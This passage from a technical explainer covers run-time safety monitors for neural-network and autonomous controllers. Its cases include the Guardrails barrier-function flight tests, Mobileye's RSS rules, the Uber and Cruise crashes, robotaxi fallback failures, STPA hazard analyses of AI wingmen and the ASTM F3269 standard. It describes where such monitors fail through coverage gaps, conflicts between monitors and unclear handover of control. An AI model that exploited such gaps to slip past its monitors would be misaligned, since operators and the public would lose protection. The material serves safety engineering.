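| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The commanded load stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
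| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the upper limit, then descend through the lower one | The aircraft stayed within both limits but moved up and down near them |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the geofence |
| Geofence and minimum altitude | Approached both in a descent of about five degrees | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and stayed within both limits |
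| Geofence, minimum altitude and load | Tried repeatedly to break them over 10 minutes | The aircraft respected the geofence and altitude limits, with small excesses in load |

The paper reports a 100 per cent success rate, with Guardrails enforcing the prescribed limits in every test, but its measurements show that the load went slightly past its limits. Guardrails limited the load by capping the command. In the simplified model, the actual load follows the command with a short delay and never overshoots, but the real aircraft's response is more complicated.

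Exceeding 4 g by a fraction of a g is harmless in an F-16, but it would matter if engineers had set the cap at the point where the structure might fail. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the cap below the true limit or using a more detailed model of the controls. A lower cap works like the margin around the safety trips, and it again leaves the pilot less freedom.

The model also treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores the wind, and assumes that the angle of attack is zero. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly during some tests. This could be dangerous because a hard turn at low speed can stall the wing. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. Until those limits are added, another protection, such as the safety trips, has to guard against a stall.

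### How much control the pilot should keep

During the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot never completely lost control, which was one of the team's aims. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ quickly fell and the pilot could manoeuvre freely again. Auto GCAS, by contrast, completes its recovery before returning control, unless the pilot intervenes.

Sharing control caused the up-and-down motion in the altitude test. As the pilot pushed towards the limit, the backup's share of control rose and the aircraft moved away from the limit. That share then fell, and the pilot's command brought the aircraft back towards it. This is a milder form of the chatter that plain switching can produce.

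The team could have reduced the motion by giving the backup more weight near the limit or by making its manoeuvre more forceful, but they chose not to so that the pilot would keep enough control there. They also found that the filter started to act rather far from the minimum altitude, which is a nuisance to a pilot who only wants to fly low. The tests don't show how often such interventions would occur in ordinary flying, because most involved deliberately flying towards a limit.

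### From human pilots to AI

Even if the fourteen successful test points had been independent and representative, the failure rate in similar cases could still be as high as about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They were not independent, because the same aircraft flew them in less than two weeks and several repeated similar manoeuvres. Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software, so a repeat of the tests by people unconnected to the company would be especially valuable.

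The flights are still much better evidence than the simulations of how the filter works on a real aircraft, including with delays that its model omits. The human pilot also deliberately tried to exceed the limits, which was a harder test than normal flying. But an AI controller might reverse its commands faster or more often than a human. The guarantee holds in theory whoever gives the commands, but in practice the load exceeded its limits because of behaviour missing from the model, and abrupt commands could make that error larger.

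The 2024 simulations included a neural network, but the Guardrails flights on a real aircraft did not. Have Leash, a flight test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues proposed in 2022, would let a neural network fly a real aircraft as a wingman under a barrier-function filter, with the safety trips and a human pilot as backups.

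## Driverless cars: safe-distance rules and fallback stops

In the Guardrails flights, the monitor enforced fixed limits, such as a minimum altitude. On a road, the limit is usually another vehicle, whose driver may brake or swerve at any moment. A monitor for a driverless car therefore needs assumptions about what other drivers will do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

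RSS does not try to prevent every crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay parked. The aim is that the car never causes a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
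- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The Mobileye proposal turns these rules into formulas because test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety. Showing that a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the driving software would mean driving them again. The formulas, like the Simplex proof, still hold when engineers retrain the planner, the software that chooses the car's manoeuvres. In this proposal, the planner learns by reinforcement learning.

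### The minimum following distance

The first rule requires a gap large enough for the car to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly:

minimum gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v is the car's speed and v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the car's maximum acceleration during that time. After that, the car brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle in front brakes at a rate of at most b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

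If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55 metres to stop. The car in front, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The follower therefore needs a gap of about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving at the initial speed. If it can brake at 6 m/s², 22 metres is enough.

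| Follower's braking | Gap if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 10 m/s² | Gap if it could stop instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40 m | 45 m | 65 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22 m | 27 m | 47 m |
| 8 m/s² | 13 m | 18 m | 38 m |

The formula gives the boundary of the recoverable set for a car whose backup manoeuvre is to brake at b. When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not move off. The proof considers each unsafe period in turn. Each period begins at the minimum gap, from which the proper response prevents contact, and ends with the car either stopped or at a safe distance.

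The monitor calculates a separate limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest. This takes little computation, but it works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, that requirement could conflict with braking for the car in front.

A similar formula sets a minimum sideways distance. The situation is dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short, so two cars can drive safely side by side while they keep enough sideways room between them. The required response applies to whichever distance became too short last. If one car drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting, and the other must not move towards it. If the first car keeps coming, the other must brake or steer away, provided this doesn't break its duties to anyone else.

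### What the formula assumes about other drivers

The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than b_f. Suppose the follower keeps the 22-metre gap from the example, but the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the follower hits it at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). A much higher b_f would make this rarer, but the car would then follow so far back that it would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what every driver may expect of others.

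*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies mathematical proofs about moving systems. The paper proved that cars obeying the rule do not collide along their direction of travel, and converted the model into code for simulations. Such a proof can rule out errors in the reasoning, but it assumes that the braking values are correct.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined those values in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, part of a joint project with Intel, which employed Weast and owned Mobileye. How hard the car in front can brake depends on brake upgrades, tyres and even the strength of the driver's leg. The follower's own braking is also uncertain, because brakes overheat, tyres wear, and a car in a bend has already used some of its grip to turn. A car that always kept a worst-case distance would be safe but hardly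 usable. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² while the car in front can still brake at 8 m/s², the gap in the example grows to 206 metres.

They also found collisions that the formula misses because it compares only where the two vehicles stop, and they can touch before then. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that brakes at only 4 m/s², both travelling at 20 m/s. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the car would stop well behind the lorry's stopping point. But the lorry slows first, and the car gains almost 2 metres on it before their speeds match, so the car needs at least that much room. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the follower brakes more gently than the vehicle in front might. The error would appear if a designer entered realistic values for a heavy lorry. Koopman and colleagues corrected it by also checking the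 gap when the two speeds are equal.

One way to handle uncertainty about driving conditions is to divide them into many small sets, each with firm limits on grip, slope and other factors. The safety proof then holds within each set, and the remaining risk is that the car has misjudged which set it is in. This allows shorter gaps on dry roads. But someone still has to show statistically how reliably the car recognises ice, and the surface can change while the car is braking.

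Other critics question how RSS assigns blame. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that sensing delays can give two cars different times for when the danger began, and RSS judges their behaviour from that moment. It keeps an adjusted form of the central claim that a car following the policy is not responsible for a crash. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its equations precisely but not the logic of its duties and permissions, so nobody can work out what the rules jointly imply. It proposes adding a formal logic of obligation.

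None of this work shows how often an RSS monitor would brake needlessly in real traffic. RSS also needs correct measurements of the vehicles and people around the car. In the two best-documented injuries caused by self-driving cars, the software had misinterpreted what was in front of the car.

### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

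| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects her and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | New classification: a bicycle, not moving |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | New classification: an unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | New classification: a bicycle in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
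| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator starts to steer |

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. For one second, the software held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. Other vehicles had run into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months. Rear-end collisions were therefore a real concern, although the count does not separate those that followed needless stops from those that followed ordinary ones.

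After the delay, the car braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The car also had a limit on how fast braking could build up. Reaching 7 m/s² from nothing took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the car recognised the danger. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39. Removing the delay but keeping the limit on build-up would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. As with the two protections on the A330, the combined effect of the limits was much larger than one would expect from any one of them alone.

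These limits left the human operator as the main protection, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars. The NTSB criticised this decision and Uber's oversight of its operators.

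The Volvo also had an independent safety monitor, its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority when they conflicted.

Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, so the real result would probably have been worse. In the 17 successful runs, slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear. Uber's decision not to brake hard for a crash it could not avoid was therefore weak, because when a hazard is moving, a small error in its predicted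 path can make an avoidable crash appear unavoidable. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as it was allowed to even when this would only make the crash less severe, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Uber's software held back an intervention that might have helped, but a fallback manoeuvre can also do harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car then carried out its fallback manoeuvre and made her injury worse.

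Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the first collision. The car slowed slightly just before it hit the woman, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. It could have stayed there, but Cruise says in its account of the findings that the car classified the impact as a side collision rather than a frontal one. It therefore pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) to reach the kerb, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

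CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but did not register this because of a location error. Pulling over therefore could not clear the lane, which is the reason for doing it after a minor side collision. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. Exponent found no fault in the sensors, and concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred.

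Pulling over is a safe fallback only if the space around and beneath the car is clear, and the Cruise software started moving the car without establishing that it was. The choice of fallback also relied on the same mistaken interpretation of the collision as the rest of the driving software, so it had no independent check. After an impact, even a small chance that a person is under the car justifies staying put and perhaps blocking a lane for some minutes, because moving may kill them.

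Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reports that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases. Fortune (2024) reports that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the woman and left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits the same month. The omission also matters for anyone assessing a fallback manoeuvre, because the company that designed the manoeuvre owns the recordings that show whether it caused harm.

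### When the stopped car is the hazard

Staying stopped would have been right in San Francisco, but it is not safe everywhere. A car can safely stand in a car park indefinitely, but in a fast traffic lane its safety depends on every approaching driver seeing it and stopping. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop. Under RSS, a driver who hit the stopped car from behind would be at fault, but the people in the stopped car could still be hurt.

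Police in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported on 1 April 2026 that more than 100 robotaxis had stopped because of a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes cars operated by the technology company Baidu that stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some passengers were afraid to get out. One got a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The police reported no injuries.

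A fault in shared software or communications can stop many cars at once, so a fleet is at risk even if each car's fallback works as designed. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had a similar effect without any car breaking down, because it turned off traffic lights across about a third of the city. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited too long for an answer. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other drivers to swerve around them.

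This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 50 a minute, 100 cars are waiting after 10 minutes, and the next one will wait two and a half minutes for a reply. Asking for confirmation makes each car more cautious as long as requests are rare and independent, but a power cut triggers many at once.

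Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. It also warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or during a fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the cars were blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment out of caution. It said it was now giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

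About a dozen Waymo cars got stuck among crowds and closed roads after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Sudden stops can also hurt the people on board. A September 2026 TechCrunch investigation, cited in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, found that test drivers at Waymo and at Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had suffered sprains and whiplash, often when a car braked for debris that wasn't there.

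These cases show that fallback stops can create hazards, but not how often they do. Engadget also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that Waymo's cars were involved in roughly 65 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. But crash counts can miss the harm from a blocked ambulance or a passenger stranded on a ring road.

Making the cars less ready to stop is also dangerous. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars entered one closure on Route 101, and that the incidents continued after Waymo made corrections in response to similar ones in May. Driving on decisively may help at a dark junction but can kill a road worker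 in a closed lane. As in the Cruise crash, the difficulty is recognising which situation the car is in.

### Rules for the fallback manoeuvre

UN Regulation No. 157 prescribes a fallback for cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" 10 seconds after the first request. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. The car must switch on its hazard lights and slow to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The original rule kept the car in its lane and applied only up to 60 km/h. Later amendments allowed lane changes and raised the maximum to 130 km/h. Stopping from that speed at 4 m/s² takes about nine seconds and 163 metres.

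The braking limit helps the traffic behind, but it can't protect a car once it has stopped in a live lane. The regulation is also written for cars with someone in the driver's seat who can move them afterwards, so it is a poor model for a robotaxi.

US federal policy began with voluntary guidance. In 2016, the Department of Transportation suggested that a car with a fault should come to a safe stop, preferably outside an active traffic lane. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving and recommended that NHTSA make it mandatory for developers to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary. In the Cruise and Waymo cases, regulators responded to unsafe behaviour after it occurred, with recalls and permit restrictions. Regulators can use these measures against hazards that no rule anticipated, but only after the cars have exposed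 the public to them.

After a breakdown, a human truck driver sets out warning triangles, which a driverless truck cannot do. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks stopped on a highway shoulder use cab-mounted warning beacons instead. The truck drivers' association that publishes Land Line objected to relaxing the standards. The exemption does not help a truck that stops before it reaches the shoulder.

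## A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman and its safety monitor

Designers had specified both Uber's one-second delay and Cruise's pull-over, and both did harm in situations the designers had not planned for. Hazard analysis tries to find such situations before engineers build the system. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied one hazard analysis method to a hypothetical flight test named Have Leash, in which a neural network flies in formation with a crewed aircraft. They describe the study as the first to use the method on a neural network with run-time assurance.

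### Accidents as failures of control

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas many hazard analyses start with a part that might break and follow the consequences. Control fails when a person or computer gives a command that is wrong in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed, which can happen even if no part has broken. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis.

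Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to another aircraft. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. For every command in the diagram, they look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe in one of four ways:

- **Given:** the controller gives the command when it should not.
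- **Not given:** the controller does not give the command when it should.
- **Wrong timing:** the command comes too early or too late.
- **Wrong duration:** the command lasts too long or stops too soon. As *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes, this applies only to continuous commands.

Each unsafe control action then needs an explanation of how it could arise and a requirement that would prevent it.

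*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the method with an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel. Its software treats sideways drift at altitude as a sign of a strong crosswind on the runway and aborts the landing. The remote operator has a report of calm wind on the ground, expects the aircraft to land, and so does not order it to. Both decisions are reasonable given the information available to each, but the aircraft may run out of fuel.

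### Three layers of protection

Have Leash starts with the two aircraft apart. The crewed lead aircraft flies a planned manoeuvre, and the neural network has to bring the second aircraft, the wingman, into formation with it. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a Learjet with similar test equipment, and would carry a safety pilot and a test engineer.

The network's commands go through a safety filter, which uses barrier functions to keep the wingman away from the lead aircraft and inside the test area. An envelope monitor, made up of the aircraft's existing safety trips, can disconnect both the network and the filter and give control to the safety pilot. The pilot can also take over at any time. A control selector sends the aircraft either the filtered commands or the pilot's.

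Hobbs and colleagues list six hazards for this arrangement.

| Hazard | Losses it could cause |
|---|---|
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground | Injury or death, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft |
| The aircraft loses control | The same |
| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | The same, plus the consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too violently for the pilot or airframe | Injury or death, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft |
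| The aircraft does not keep the test data | Failed test |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned test | Failed test |

The analysis takes the hazard of violent manoeuvres from Auto GCAS's "do no harm" rule and applies it to both the filter and the network. It also counts a failed test as a loss, so an unnecessary intervention is an unsafe control action even when it endangers nobody.

### Wrong data about the lead aircraft

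One unsafe control action is the filter itself steering the wingman too close to the lead, which could happen if the lead's reported position is wrong. Under the proposed requirement, the filter must compare its inputs with their recent history and with what an aircraft can physically do. If an input is implausible, the filter must alert the safety pilot that it has failed.

This check would catch sudden jumps in the lead's reported position much more easily than slow drift. If the position jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second, the report must be wrong. If the error grows by 2 metres per second, the lead appears to have changed speed slightly, and after 20 seconds the reported position is wrong by 40 metres. To catch drift, Hobbs and colleagues rely on the pilot looking out of the window, which is possible because the test takes place only by day and in clear weather. An aircraft with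 nobody on board would need another independent source of the lead's position.

### No safe command left

The filter may also fail to give a command needed to keep the wingman within its limits. This could happen if the crew switches the filter off in flight and back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead or outside the test area. The proposed requirement is that the controls check for either condition and alert the crew before they switch the filter back on.

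As written, the check is too weak, because an aircraft can be within its limits but outside the recoverable set. An aircraft 1,000 metres from the geofence passes the check when the crew switches the filter on, but at 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank it needs about 2,350 metres to turn away, so it will still cross the boundary. In the study, the wingman must start each test far enough from the geofence and the lead for the filter to work. The same condition should apply whenever the crew switches the filter back on.

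The filter's own limits can conflict too. If the wingman is flying between the lead and the geofence when the lead turns towards it, there may be no command that avoids both the lead and the boundary. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, therefore requires a mathematical analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all its limits together. Have Leash requires an alert to the pilot if the filter can't find a safe command, but by then there may be little time to act. Designers could also rank the limits, as Auto GCAS's designers did, so that the filter lets the wingman cross the boundary rather than hit the lead.

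### Conflict between the filter and the envelope monitor

Two monitors can each work correctly and still cause an accident together. Suppose the filter turns the wingman hard to avoid the lead aircraft, and the turn exceeds one of the envelope monitor's limits. The envelope monitor then disconnects both the network and the filter, and the pilot suddenly has to finish the avoidance turn by hand.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to prevent collisions and boundary crossings without exceeding the envelope monitor's limits. This reduces the filter's authority, so it has to act earlier. For example, if the envelope monitor trips at 60 degrees of bank and the filter stays 5 degrees below that, the distance needed to turn away from the geofence grows from about 2,350 to 2,860 metres. The study leaves open how large this buffer should be. It probably can't be zero, because the load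 on the X-62A slightly exceeded its limits in the later Guardrails flights even though the filter capped the commands.

Sensor noise can also trip the envelope monitor when the aircraft is close to a limit but still within it. The study lists lost test data as the only consequence of a false intervention. In close formation, the result could be worse, because the pilot's commands go straight to the control selector and bypass the filter. If the wingman is 90 metres from the lead and closing at 30 m/s, the pilot has three seconds to prevent a collision.

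A separate rule would give the pilot more time. Between 300 and 100 feet from the lead, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second, which leaves at least 10 seconds at 100 feet. But this is one of four "soft" constraints, which the network should learn in training but the filter does not enforce. Another is to stay out of the jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead. Because the filter does not account for jet wash, it could steer the wingman into it to avoid a collision, and the wingman could lose control. Under the proposed requirement, the safety pilot has to watch for this. Rowanhill and colleagues argue that a filter can help a neural network meet military airworthiness criteria, but they likewise accept that their argument on software hazards covers only those that the filter's limits prevent.

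### Confusion over who is flying

The envelope monitor signals to the pilot whether it has handed over control, and this signal can be wrong. If the display shows that the pilot has control while the network is still flying, the pilot may intervene and spoil the test. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if the display shows that the network is flying after the monitor has handed over control, the pilot may not steer, leaving nobody in control of the aircraft.

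The proposed requirement is for the monitor to report the correct status and for the crew to follow a contingency plan if an error can't be corrected. This states the goal but not how to achieve it. In the control structure, the control selector separately reports whose commands it is using, so a more specific safeguard would be for a computer to compare the two reports and warn the pilot if they disagree.

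Of the study's 16 requirements for the filter's output, seven involve alerting the pilot or engineer, or relying on the pilot to watch or take over. The analysis also covers pilot errors, including distraction and losing sight of the lead aircraft. Under its proposal, a distracted pilot should end the test, but someone who is distracted may not realise it. Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX also relied on pilots to correct a false command. Relying on a pilot is more reasonable in Have Leash, where a safety pilot knows the test plan and has the job of watching for trouble, but it would not work for an uncrewed aircraft.

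### Early requirements, but no probabilities

The method's main benefit is that engineers can find these problems while the system is still a diagram. Hobbs and colleagues credit the analysis with showing the need for six of the diagram's 17 signals inside the wingman, including the control selector's report to the pilot. They also found that the crew would have to change the geofence during flights, and specified that the crew should do so only while the safety pilot is flying.

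The analysis does not estimate how likely the unsafe control actions are. A wrong position report and a mismatch between feet per second and knots both get a requirement, even if one is far more likely than the other. Designers still have to decide what rates of missed and false interventions are acceptable and show that the system achieves them. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) adds a way to rank unsafe control actions, using electric vertical-takeoff aircraft as a case study.

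Engineers can gather some evidence on these rates by running a monitor without letting it act. In Have Raider, an earlier formation test that engineers analysed with STPA in 2015, the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened. The Air Force Research Laboratory did the same with run-time assurance on a satellite under neural-network control, and calls this "shadow mode". Shadow mode lets engineers count false interventions at no risk to the vehicle, but they can't see how the vehicle would respond if the monitor actually intervened.

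The method also can't prove that the list of dangers is complete. With 17 signals and four ways for each to be unsafe, the analysts can check that they have considered all 68 combinations, but they have to think of the circumstances in which each would be dangerous. The tables for the filter include no command of the wrong duration, although a filter could hold an avoidance turn so long that the wingman reaches the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress and the requirements as early.

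Flaws inside a component are harder to find this way. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that every study it surveyed treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis, and it proposes an extension to address this. On the A330, the standard method would have identified the danger of pitching down on a false angle-of-attack reading, which Airbus had already considered, but it would not necessarily have revealed that two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get through the filter.

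### What has flown since

There appears to be no published report of a Have Leash flight. Singletary and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, their Guardrails tests were the first use of barrier-function control on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Two of them had worked with Hobbs on the earlier simulations, so they would probably have known if Have Leash had flown first.

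Later projects have covered parts of the plan. The magazine Aerospace America reports that a programme to extend Guardrails from human pilots to AI began in July 2025 with a simulation phase. The Air Force used another developer's AI controller to evaluate updated limits in the X-62A safety-rule tests of April 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

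The closest later use of STPA came before a real flight of the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. On 25 July 2023, controllers trained by reinforcement learning flew it for the first time, in a three-hour sortie. Limiters capped the size of their commands. An automatic cut-off would disconnect them if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits, and a remote pilot could also disconnect them. Bowers and Thomas describe three analysis sessions totalling 11 days, in which the team assumed that the AI "could do anything at any time" and asked whether these protections would be enough.

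They found three weaknesses:

- **The limiters checked each command separately.** They did not prevent dangerous combinations of commands or growing oscillations. For example, a limiter that allows between 0 and 3 g would pass commands of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.5, 2 and 0 g in succession.
- **The cut-off limits were hard to change.** Testers could not set them to a safer speed or altitude for a trial, so they could test the cut-off only by flying to the real limits.
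- **The remote pilot could not tell directly whether the AI was flying.** The display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but the AI was not always in control in that mode.

The first weakness resembles that of the original MCAS, which limited each command but not the series of commands as a whole. The third is the confusion that the Have Leash analysis had predicted, this time in a real aircraft.

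The Air Force Research Laboratory announced that the mission had "proved out" a multilayered safety framework. Bowers and Thomas more cautiously call the framework "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's design was already fixed when they did their analysis, so the team had to use test procedures to work around some of the problems. Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design instead. They also judge STPA effective at finding new hazards, but Thomas helped develop it, and they did not compare it with another method that might have found the same weaknesses.

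## The aviation standard for run-time assurance and the test evidence it needs

A hazard analysis can list what a safety monitor must do, but it can't show whether the finished monitor is reliable enough to fly. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the international standards body ASTM, defines which parts a run-time assurance system needs and where an unmanned aircraft may rely on it. The standard contains no test programme, so designers have to work out how much evidence is enough.

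### Assured parts around an unassured function

Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, the evidence that developers gather before certification. The standard lets a function without this evidence fly if assured components bound its behaviour. A component is assured if there is enough evidence that its developers worked with the necessary rigour. The unassured function, which ASTM calls a complex function, may be a neural network, a car part with a long service history, or software whose source code the designer can't obtain.

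The standard requires four assured components:

- **The input manager** checks incoming data, including whether related measurements fit together, and passes only trustworthy data to the other components.
- **The safety monitor** watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and chooses which controller is in command.
- **The switch** passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.
- **The recovery function** is the backup controller. If there are several, the monitor needs a rule for choosing between them.

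Apart from the input manager, this is the Simplex arrangement. A safety filter fits the standard less easily. Guardrails, for example, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, but the standard's switch must select one or the other.

The designer sets two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, marks where the aircraft stops being safe, and if the aircraft crosses it, the run-time assurance system has failed. The inner limit is the trigger threshold. The backup flies the aircraft in the recovery region between the two. The monitor may return control to the complex function when the aircraft is back inside the threshold, but the backup may have to stay in command.

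An appendix on ground-collision avoidance treats the human pilot as the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes another of the standard's examples, an autopilot for light aircraft that keeps learning in flight. Its first backup is a conventional control function, and its second is the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

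### Coverage, and how gaps shrink the operation

A backup is useful only where a monitor can detect that the aircraft needs it. The standard therefore defines coverage as an overlap:

coverage = (points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour) ∩ (points where a backup can keep the aircraft safe)

Each point is a combination of conditions, such as speed, height and wind. The designer must calculate the coverage and keep the aircraft inside it whenever the aircraft depends on the system. Nagarajan and colleagues describe handling a gap in coverage by either developing another monitor or backup that works there or forbidding the aircraft to operate there.

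Suppose a company wants a delivery drone to fly at up to 120 metres in winds of up to 14 m/s. The drone has two backups. An automatic landing works at any height in winds of up to 10 m/s, and a parachute works above 40 metres in winds of up to 14 m/s. It also has two monitors. One uses satellite positioning, which buildings block below 30 metres. The other uses a downward-facing camera, which works below 50 metres in winds of up to 8 m/s.

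| Height | Winds in which a monitor works | Winds in which a backup works | Covered winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–120 m | Up to 14 m/s | Up to 14 m/s | Up to 14 m/s |
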